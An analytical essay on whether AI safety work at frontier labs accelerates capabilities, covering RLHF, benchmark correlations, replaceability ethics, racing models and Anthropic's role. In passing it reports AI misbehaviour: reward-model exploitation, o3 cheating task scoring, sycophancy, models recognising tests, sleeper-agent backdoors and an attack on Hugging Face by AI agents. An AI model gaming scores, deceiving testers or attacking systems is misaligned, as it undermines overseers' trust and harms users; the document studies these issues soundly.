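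Even someone who knows every detail of a project may be unable to classify it as safety or capabilities work. One of the anonymous experts in 80,000 Hours' survey thought the line between the two was often too fuzzy to guide decisions. Research that only makes a model safer can still do harm, for instance if it leads a company to release something it had considered too risky. This expert concluded that people worried about AI should be open to many jobs that look like capabilities work. Another expert thought that much of the best alignment research also advances capabilities, while capabilities research rarely helps alignment except by accident. If the second expert is right, people should be more suspicious of jobs with "safety" in the title, but they have little reason to expect other jobs to have hidden safety benefits.

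Todd suggests making written commitments to friends who will challenge you, because people's standards can slip gradually. The engineer could promise to resign if she spends more than half of any three months on product work. Her friends could hold her to that if she and her manager agreed on what counted as product work. The promise would be much less useful if she gradually came to call the same work safety because everyone around her did.

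## Does safety work at a lab speed up AI, and does speed matter?

RLHF began as safety research and was later used to train ChatGPT. Critics of RLHF and one of its inventors have tried to estimate by how many weeks it shortened the time until AGI.

### How RLHF works

RLHF trains a *reward model*, a separate network that learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and then trains the main model to score well with it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran both steps in a continuous loop to train the backflipping robot. Contractors compared clips one or two seconds long, taking about three to five seconds per comparison. People judged less than 1% of what the software did, and half an hour to five hours of their time was enough for most of the simulated robots and Atari games. On a few tasks, the software did better when trained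 on human comparisons than on the game's real score.

In the same experiments, the software learned to exploit mistakes in the reward model if the researchers stopped collecting comparisons early. In the table tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally forever. Fresh comparisons corrected this because people could mark down the new behaviour as it appeared.

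OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in a project called InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to some of a set of 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked several answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these rankings. Finally, an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model so that its answers to a further 31,000 prompts scored well with the reward model.

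Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. The final training of that larger InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for GPT-3. So with less than 2% of the original computing, plus the contractors' paid work, OpenAI improved the answers more, in its raters' judgment, than it would have by making the model a hundred times larger.

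The gains in safety were real but less consistent. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked to be toxic. It was no less biased. Ouyang and colleagues had mainly trained it to be helpful, and in most cases it would follow a harmful instruction, which they call perhaps its greatest limitation.

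They also concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was, for the time being, more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for what OpenAI's customers wanted. They meant this as good news for alignment, but someone who fears faster AI would take it to mean that a safety team had found a cheaper way to improve the product.

### How many weeks did it cost?

ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months of its release. In January 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He thought RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and other fixes could make up much of the difference. More generally, he expected safety research to account for only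 a small part of AI progress, since few people do it and they aren't trying to speed up AI.

In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He calls the guesses "wild", and they cover only his own contribution, not everything that followed from RLHF.

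Oliver Habryka of LessWrong had already objected, in the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that RLHF mattered far more than the post allowed. He argued that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He credited most of that to RLHF, the only substantial difference he saw between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was a conversational assistant anyone could easily use, and that the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were.

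Habryka and Christiano got closer to agreeing once they put their estimates in the same units. Habryka thought total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano could accept that. He estimated that without the ChatGPT release, AGI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does. If RLHF accounts for at least half of that, as he believed, it brought AGI at least four to eight weeks closer. So even Habryka, the critic, estimated a speedup of only months, though he worried as much about drawing large, less careful companies into the race as about the lost time.

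The best evidence on how much RLHF contributed comes from comparing models trained with and without it. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-3.5 in 2022. One was trained to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest, and the other was trained by full reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the second was only modestly better. One commenter had found the first unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT obviously better on the day it came out. The two versions may also have differed in other ways, including their training text.

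InstructGPT provides a cleaner comparison. Contractors preferred it about 73% of the time to a baseline that had only imitated demonstrations. "Nearly as well" therefore understates the benefit of RLHF, though the advantage is smaller than the one over plain GPT-3. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users in February 2023. An outsider had guessed that it was trained without RLHF, and Habryka took its behavior as a sign that imitation alone couldn't produce a chatbot fit to sell. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since older models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as it did. Neither man could prove his case because neither knew how Microsoft had trained it.

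Christiano also thought RLHF did not seem to increase the capabilities most relevant to catastrophic risk. That looks less certain now than it did in 2023. The reinforcement learning that made o1 and DeepSeek's models much better at mathematics resembles the last step of InstructGPT, except that an automatic check of the answer replaces the reward model. DeepSeek even used a variant of PPO. OpenAI had developed PPO for games and robots, so somebody could have tried this without RLHF. But if years of practice with RLHF made reinforcement learning on language models easier, RLHF had larger side effects than either man allowed for.

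### What safety gained

From the start, Christiano expected that RLHF would not make superhuman AI safe, because it would fail once people could no longer judge a model's actions. He wanted to work on that problem. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on costly human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail later. A working version would show them that it was practical. It would also provide the parts for more ambitious methods, such as *debate*, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

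Some of this happened. Anthropic's constitutional AI uses much of the same method as RLHF, but a model makes many of the comparisons. *Sleeper Agents* tested whether RLHF removes hidden bad behaviour, which nobody could have tested before RLHF existed. Safety researchers are better placed than they were before 2017 because they can now run the method whose failures they argue about.

The ambitious methods took much longer. Christiano had expected debate and similar ideas to start giving interesting results on a fairly small version of GPT-3, but he later thought he had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred. He found the most compelling argument against his work to be that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on things that worked with small models. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work did less to speed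 up AI, but having RLHF early also helped safety less if the follow-up research had to wait for larger models.

Critics also worry that RLHF hides problems, because it rewards a model for answers that look good to a person, which can include flattery and convincing mistakes. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without it, or deliberately use weak supervisors to see how a model misleads them. He also thinks that without RLHF, companies would have hidden the same problems with cruder fixes. He is probably right about the companies, but researchers still have to look for failures that RLHF has made harder to see.

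He thought it was unwise in any case to hold back a method because it makes AI more useful. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters turn against them. The comparison works if most of the danger comes from AI that ignores what people want, but less well if the danger comes from rapid investment in AI generally, because a more useful product attracts more investment.

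### Scaling laws and induction heads

In the same discussion, Christiano said that the big argument against safety-minded researchers was their work on training language models, not RLHF. The clearest example is the scaling laws work by Kaplan, Amodei and others, which showed competitors that larger training runs were worth paying for.

Part of their advice was wrong. They recommended that a developer with ten times as much computing power make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, beat a model four times its size that was trained with the same computing power on less text. Labs that followed the earlier advice had wasted some of their money. The original paper probably still sped AI up on balance, because knowing that scaling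 up works matters more than knowing the best proportions.

In return, safety researchers got a forecasting tool. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But safety researchers mostly want to forecast specific abilities, such as helping to make a weapon or deceiving testers, and the loss doesn't show whether a model will have them.

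Interpretability research has also contributed to AI capabilities, though less obviously. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described *induction heads*, small circuits inside a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what followed it. If a text mentions "Harry Potter" and "Harry" later appears again, an induction head helps the model predict "Potter". The researchers argued that these circuits explain much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

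Later that year, a group based mainly at Stanford was trying to replace *attention*, the part of a transformer that relates each word to the others and takes a lot of computation on long texts. Existing alternatives did badly on a test the group based on Anthropic's finding, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, that could pass it. A successor called Hyena, whose designers also cited Anthropic's interpretability work, matched a transformer's quality with about 20% less training computation on passages of about 2,000 words or word fragments. The team behind Mamba, a related design from December 2023, used the induction test again. Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

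So a finding about how models work did help engineers design new ones, as Nate Soares feared when he decided to keep MIRI's results private. It probably sped up AI only a little, since researchers already had a similar memory test from 2016, which the Stanford group also used. The leading labs haven't said whether their best models use anything descended from this work. But the Anthropic researchers could hardly have predicted this use when they published, and a rule of weighing side effects in advance won't catch cases like this one.

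### A test for safety research

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed such a rule in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They noted that a smarter model makes fewer blunders but can also do more damage if it has bad aims or a malicious user. Raising a safety score by making the model smarter therefore doesn't clearly make anyone safer.

They asked researchers to measure how much a method improves a safety goal, such as resisting attacks or noticing unfamiliar inputs, and how much it improves general capability. As proxies for general capability, they suggested measures such as accuracy at recognising images or scores in Atari games. Good safety research should improve the balance between safety and general capability. More cautious researchers should look for methods that leave general capability roughly unchanged.

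Their example is *anomaly detection*, which means detecting that an input is unlike anything in the model's training data. Image classifiers get better at this as they become more accurate, so a more accurate classifier deserves no special credit for doing so. But methods that improve anomaly detection well beyond what a model's accuracy would predict do pass the test, and some methods achieve this.

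Hendrycks and Mazeika were suspicious of training models on people's preferences for ordinary tasks, because people prefer smarter assistants. Yet InstructGPT, which was trained this way, might do rather well on their test of whether a safety method also makes models smarter in general. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made GPT-3 slightly worse at several standard tasks, including translation and reading comprehension, and they had to adjust the training to recover most of the loss. InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 but not generally smarter on those tasks. It was also a much better product, which the tasks don't measure. A test that looks for gains in intelligence can therefore miss a method that speeds up AI by attracting customers.

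Some safety researchers say they have to advance capabilities because the important problems appear only in stronger models. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that researchers can work on plenty of neglected problems without advancing capabilities, and can wait for others to build the stronger models. Christiano's experience with debate supports them on this point. Their advice is harder to follow inside a frontier lab, where the people building the stronger model may ask the safety team for help.

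### Which safety scores rise with capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika later worked with Ren and colleagues to study how much existing safety benchmarks measure something other than capability. They collected scores from 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Models that did well on one test usually did well on the others, and the team used principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores to a single number, which captured about 71% of the variation.

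They then ranked the models by this number and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The team counted anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
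|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, for research on scalable oversight | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
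| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. Of the benchmarks in the table, MT-Bench comes closest to measuring what RLHF trains for, and its scores rise with capability much as an intelligence test's would. More capable models also know more about what is ethical, but they did not act more ethically in the two tests of behaviour. Ren and colleagues warn against relying too much on this distinction between knowing and acting, because they found that plausible arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would track capability.

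The choice of formula can matter as much as the topic. Suppose one model gives 50% confidence to every answer and gets half of them right, while another gives 90% and gets nine in ten right. Each model's confidence matches its accuracy exactly. But the first scores 0.25 and the second 0.09 on a common measure called the Brier score, where lower is better, because it also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy.

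A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful if researchers compare safety methods on the same model, so that a difference in scores can't come from one model being smarter. Ren and colleagues doubt that companies will stick to this. They cite one part of a bias benchmark, which its creators included as an ordinary reading test for comparison with the part that measures bias. Scores on the reading test had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety result.

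The correlations suggest that safety researchers could leave many of these problems to the people making models bigger. Those who want to do good at a lab should look for problems that will remain or get worse, such as sycophancy and weapons knowledge.

### Do more capable models behave more safely?

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the full study with newer ones. In March 2025, several of the same researchers published MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from accuracy. It records the answer a model normally gives to a question, then pressures the model to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

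Other results from 2025 are mixed. OpenAI's o3 was more capable than o1, but it made up facts in 33% of its answers to a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for o1. METR found that o3 tried to cheat the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. But Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than the previous version to take illegitimate shortcuts on tasks that invite them. Anthropic had worked on that problem specifically, so the improvement can't be due to greater capability alone.

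In 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released by nearly every measure it had, but thought it probably posed a greater risk from misalignment than any model before it. A more capable model can misbehave less often and still be more dangerous, because people trust it with harder work and its rare failures do more harm. The attack on Hugging Face that July required skills that 2024 models did not have. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, so some of the measured improvement in alignment may not carry over to real use.

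Recent evidence doesn't support the idea that AI automatically becomes safe as it becomes more capable. Some faults go away as models improve, but others need deliberate work, and the worst possible outcome gets worse. Speeding up AI therefore needs more justification than it would if capability alone made AI safe.

### When does a lost week matter?

If AI progress speeds up by a week, safety researchers have one week less to work, but which week they lose depends on what prompts safety work. Suppose funding, recruits and political attention arrive only when a model impresses people. Then if RLHF brought ChatGPT forward by a week, it also brought the reaction to ChatGPT forward by a week. The lost week came from the period before the reaction, when few people were working on safety. Christiano sees it this way and doesn't consider it a major loss.

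Suppose instead that progress in safety depends mainly on how much time passes, because it takes years to train researchers, pass laws and solve problems that have to be tackled in order. Bringing AI development forward by a week then removes a week of safety work from the end, when the field would have been largest and best prepared.

Both descriptions are partly right. The number of people working on AI safety more than doubled in the three years after 2022, and within a year of ChatGPT's release governments had set up institutes to test models, so much of the effort did follow advances in capability. But California didn't pass a law on frontier AI until 2025, and new researchers still need years of training, however alarming the latest model is.

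According to the *overhang* argument, which 80,000 Hours raises in its career review, slowing down can itself be harmful because unused computing power piles up. Christiano similarly argued that without RLHF, people would have kept underestimating language models, then suddenly realized their mistake and rushed to invest. He thought effects like these would "claw back most of the benefits" of the delay.

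The size of an overhang depends on what accumulates during a halt. Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, and that developers normally use four times as much computing power each year as the year before, mostly by spending more. After a five-year halt, a developer with its old budget could train with four times as much computing power as before, which is only one year's normal growth. If its budget also rose to what it would have been without the halt, the jump would be 4⁵, or about a thousandfold.

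Critics of the argument expect a jump closer to the small one, because chipmakers build factories to meet demand and would build fewer if nobody were training larger models. That is a good answer for a halt to all frontier AI, but a weaker one for a halt to training alone, since companies would keep buying chips to run their existing models and could later use those chips for training. Researchers might also keep finding more efficient methods by working on small models. A government could limit the danger of a sudden jump by lifting a cap on computing power gradually.

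The argument has little historical support. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for other technologies that had jumped back to their old trend after a pause and found no clear example. However, none of the technologies he examined closely resembles AI, where software can spread to existing machines overnight.

One commenter on Christiano's post asked why people couldn't simply decide not to rush when the pause ended. The commenter also doubted that more advanced AI would be a better setting for alignment research, since it would help reckless people too. Christiano would reply to the second worry that researchers need systems close to the dangerous ones to see the failures that matter. He expected the great majority of effective safety work to come at that stage.

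This makes Christiano's defence hard to apply to current work. He was defending work from 2017 to 2020, when there were few safety researchers and losing a week mattered little. He also preferred that the decisive training runs cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because heavy spending early on leaves less room for a sudden increase later. Anthropic alone now spends billions of dollars on computing every few months, which has used up much of that room. If the systems of 2026 are similar enough to dangerous ones that researchers can use them to study how dangerous systems fail, then this is the period when Christiano thought safety research would most need time.

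## Would the work happen anyway?

Engineers at frontier labs often defend their jobs by saying that somebody else would do the work if they refused, and Anthropic defends its existence with a similar argument. The claim could easily be true of one engineer but false of a company, because a lab can fill a vacancy in a few weeks, while few people could have founded another Anthropic.

### George and his replacement

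Bernard Williams described the best-known case of this kind in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, so his wife has to support them and their small children, which strains the whole family. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older man replies that the laboratory won't close if he refuses, and that the job will go to a rival with no scruples who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

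Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences, and by that standard George should obviously accept the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thought many people would wonder whether this could be the right answer. He objected to *negative responsibility*, the idea that you are as responsible for what you fail to prevent as for what you do. It implies that whether George or his rival makes the weapons doesn't matter in itself. Williams thought it does matter, because each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions. George has built his life partly around his convictions, and requiring him to drop them because of what a rival would do attacks his integrity.

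Williams accepted that integrity can be outweighed. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim can save 19 of 20 prisoners by shooting the other one himself, and Williams supposed that Jim should probably do it. A safety researcher who thinks her work might help prevent human extinction could argue that her choice is more like Jim's than George's.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, defended reasoning about replacements in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He focused mainly on people who take well-paid jobs to give money away. If such a person turns down a job in a morally controversial industry, the employer hires somebody else, who does about as much harm and probably donates less. MacAskill argued that taking the job can therefore do more good than working for a charity. But he and Benjamin Todd later advised against seriously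 harmful careers in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

80,000 Hours has heard people argue that the work at AI labs would happen anyway, and doesn't find the argument strong. Hiring is imperfect, but if a lab offers you a job, you would probably do it better than the next candidate. If the work is harmful, doing it better makes things worse. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that the labs can't find enough good people, so an extra recruit increases the total work done. The charity thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to count for much. It also sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if somebody else would do it.

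George differs from most people who join a lab. Part of the reason for him to take the job is that he would pursue weapons research less enthusiastically than his rival. A frontier lab hires engineers who are good at making AI more powerful and expects them to do it as well as they can. An engineer who deliberately worked slowly would be deceiving her employer and might well lose her job to someone faster.

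### What one engineer adds

An invented example shows how much can depend on the chance of replacement. Suppose a lab offers an engineer a job that is mostly capabilities work but would also let her improve safety. Let q be the chance that somebody else fills the post if she refuses. Let c be the capability and s the safety that a person would add in the post. By accepting, she changes the total by:

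- capability added = c(you) − q·c(other)
- safety added = s(you) − q·s(other)

Suppose she is slightly better at the main job than the next candidate, so c is 1.1 for her and 1.0 for him. She also cares more about safety, so s is 0.4 for her and 0.1 for him. One unit of capability is what he would add in a year, and one unit of safety is what a full-time safety researcher would add. The job does more good than harm only if a unit of safety outweighs the harm from enough units of capability. The last column of the table assumes that she could instead take a job outside the labs and add 0.2 units of safety more than whoever would otherwise have done that job.

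| Chance q that somebody else fills the post | Capability added | Safety added | Least a unit of safety must be worth | The same, if she gives up the outside job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.71 | 4.00 |

If the lab is certain to hire someone else should she decline, she adds only a tenth of a unit of capability, and the job looks good even if safety is worth much less than capability. If the chance of replacement is 50%, safety has to be worth five times as much for the job to be worthwhile. The outside job matters just as much. If she could add 0.3 units of safety there, joining a lab that was certain to fill the position anyway would produce no net gain in safety.

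The formula also leaves out what the other candidate does if he loses the post to her. George's rival might find work at another weapons laboratory, and a good engineer can usually apply to several AI companies. Suppose the other candidate has a 50% chance of joining another lab and adding just as much there. Even if her lab would certainly have hired him, she now adds 1.1 − 1.0 + 0.5 = 0.6 units of capability to the industry by accepting. The safety figure becomes 0.35, and both figures match those for somebody with only a 50% chance of being replaced.

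People who rely on this argument therefore need to know whether the whole industry would have fewer people working on AI if they stayed out, not just whether the lab would fill the vacancy. The industry would probably have fewer if labs are as short of talent as their salaries suggest. Anthropic grew to about 5,300 employees in a year and a half, which suggests that it was adding posts quickly, and someone who joins such a company may displace nobody.

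The chance of replacement also falls as more people refuse. A lab can easily replace one engineer who turns it down on principle, but it would struggle if half the qualified applicants refused. Each of them could be right that her own refusal would achieve little, even though together they could slow the lab a great deal.

### A model of racing teams

A new company can also change how quickly its rivals move and how many precautions they take. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

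In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its ability minus s, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the teams' *enmity*. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe. If e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

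Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman looked for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The winning team's level of safety depends on what the teams know, and is never higher than 1:

- If nobody knows any team's ability, including their own, every team chooses s = μ / (n·e).
- If each team knows only its own ability, x, it chooses s = x / (e·(n − 1) + 1).
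- If everybody knows every team's ability, the leader chooses s = (its lead over the next team) / e.

When μ is 1, skipping every precaution can make up for the largest possible difference in ability. The formulas then give these average risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
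| 3 teams, e = 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 teams, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

Adding a third team or increasing the enmity between teams raises the risk in all these cases. Knowledge is dangerous too, because a weak team may know it can win only by cutting precautions, and a leader that knows its lead is small has to cut its own to stay ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that risk generally rises as teams learn more about themselves and each other, though in the table, knowing every team's ability can be safer than knowing only your own.

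Greater differences in ability make the race safer, because winning depends more on skill and teams gain less by cutting safety. If μ is 2, for example, two completely hostile teams that know nothing about their abilities will take full precautions.

One exception helps the case for a new company. If teams know only their own ability and enmity is below about 0.14, adding a third team to two makes a disaster slightly less likely. At an enmity of 0.1, the risk falls from 39.4% to 37.5%. The best of three teams will probably be better than the best of two, and a better team can take more precautions and still win. This applies only to teams that hardly mind losing to each other, and the founders of the main labs have not usually felt that way. OpenAI's founders, for example, cared a lot about not losing to Hassabis.

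The model leaves out much of what supporters say in Anthropic's favour. The teams in the model are all equally worried about disaster, so a careful company can't replace a reckless one. They also can't share safety research, persuade a government to regulate them or agree to slow down together. The model is most useful as a list of dangers that a new company has to offset.

### Did Anthropic make the race worse?

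By the model's standards, Anthropic's founding in 2021 was bad because it added a competitor and took experienced people away from OpenAI, one of the leaders. If they had stayed, OpenAI might have had a larger lead and so more time for precautions. The founders presumably doubted that OpenAI would use a lead that way. They may have been right, but by leaving they also made it harder for any lab to gain a large lead.

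In 2022, Anthropic initially tried to limit the damage by holding Claude back from release. The writer Gwern Branwen discussed the company's policy with Dario Amodei that October and got the impression that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to advance the state of the art. Some early investors, including Dustin Moskovitz, had a similar impression.

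Even an unreleased model can make rivals hurry. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders rushed to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Anthropic helped start the public race by being a capable competitor, even though it held Claude back. This is the effect of information in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, though OpenAI was acting on a rumour.

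The restraint ended no later than March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and reported that it beat GPT-4 on most of the common capability tests. Some employees have since said that holding back was a priority at the time but never a commitment. Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic made sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier, which suggests that its early reluctance was genuine. He distinguishes between breaking a promise and benefiting from a sincere reluctance that later gives way. If Anthropic did promise to hold back, he says, there is less reason to expect it to keep its other safety commitments.

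This distinction matters more for judging Amodei's honesty than for judging Anthropic's effect on the race. In either case, investors who backed the company and engineers who joined it because they expected it to stay behind the frontier were wrong about what they were supporting. Anyone who backs or joins a new company for the same reason today should expect its restraint to weaken once it has a chance to lead.

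Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a post on his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier by September 2026. He expected other companies to have trouble catching up. Anthropic, which had once followed the leaders, had become one of them.

Amodei (2026) accepts in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he thinks the race to the top makes up for this. He says many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks each of them to mention that practice to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he claims, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He concludes that the overall risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

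The hiring story is plausible, but he is the only source for it here, and candidates have an obvious reason to praise the values of the company that is hiring them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the practice but worries that some candidates mention a safety policy mainly to fit in at Anthropic. His larger objection is that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and another towards superintelligence. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence, so he doesn't think the first race makes up for the second.

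Amodei weakens his case in a footnote, where he says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic can't count all the good its example does as a reason to lead. It has to show that the extra influence a leader gets is worth the extra speed. Anthropic might need money and computing power from commercial success even to stay close behind, but it would need less than it does to lead.

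Carlsmith prefers the present to a world without Anthropic, but warns that Anthropic's staff would be doing something else in that world. Its investors and customers would be too. A bank that couldn't buy Claude would probably buy a model from OpenAI or Google, and that money would help train the company's next model. Some of the engineers who built Claude would have built GPT models instead. Both effects reduce how much Anthropic has sped up AI.

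Amodei says the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic vanished today, the best model would at first be only a few months less advanced. Anthropic may have sped up AI by more than that since 2021, because rivals have learned from its results and hurried to match them. A total of several months seems reasonable, though nobody can check it. Whether Anthropic's safety work justifies that speedup depends heavily on how much safety work its rivals would have done without its example. The best evidence in Anthropic's favour is that they adopted similar safety policies after it published its own.

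### Why not stop alone?

Someone who thinks the race is dangerous might say that Anthropic should leave it. The usual reply is that the race is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. On this view, a company that stops on its own loses its influence while the others carry on.

Some philosophers think this reply is too quick. If the other players reason much as you do, they will probably make the same choice, so you should follow the policy you would want all of you to follow, which in this case is to stop. By this argument, Anthropic should stop even if it can't reach an agreement with its rivals, because careful people at other labs may be going through the same reasoning.

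Carlsmith answers that the argument doesn't fit the actual companies. Some people in the race, and others who might enter it, have said things that suggest they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. Their decisions don't depend on the kind of reasoning Anthropic would use, so Anthropic can't infer anything about what they will do from its own choice to stop. He allows that on some theories it might be right to follow the policy these people would choose if they had wiser views, but he finds that less natural.

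This answer is good if one determined company could take the lead almost at once, but weaker if that company is well behind. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would all stop for the same reasons, and the most determined of the others needed a year to catch up. Stopping would then gain up to a year, which Katja Grace thought could be well worth it. Carlsmith doesn't estimate how far behind the determined racers are, but he doesn't need to, because he is rejecting only the claim that Anthropic must shut down alone whatever its rivals do.

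He also says that people can misuse the argument that others will build superintelligence anyway, as when somebody adds, "and I want to be part of the action." The argument works only for a person or company that does something better than the others would. It gives no reason to move faster than that requires, so a company can accept the argument and stay in the race but slow down.

### Amodei's call to slow down

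Amodei proposed something like this on 12 September 2026, two months after more than 1,300 lab employees had asked for ways to slow automated AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI companies must slow how quickly they make their models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and protect their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose halting training or technical progress.

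He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. This process, *recursive self-improvement*, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic, and he thought every frontier company should act as if the attack had been its own.

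His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give independent evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, if they could find ways to check compliance.

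The evaluators inside each lab matter to whether stopping alone is useless, because they could reassure companies that their rivals are keeping an agreement. Companies that suspect their rivals of cheating won't keep to it for long. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, letting teams learn about each other often makes the race more dangerous, but those teams have no way to make a deal. Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Competitors that agree to hold back their products can easily break competition law.

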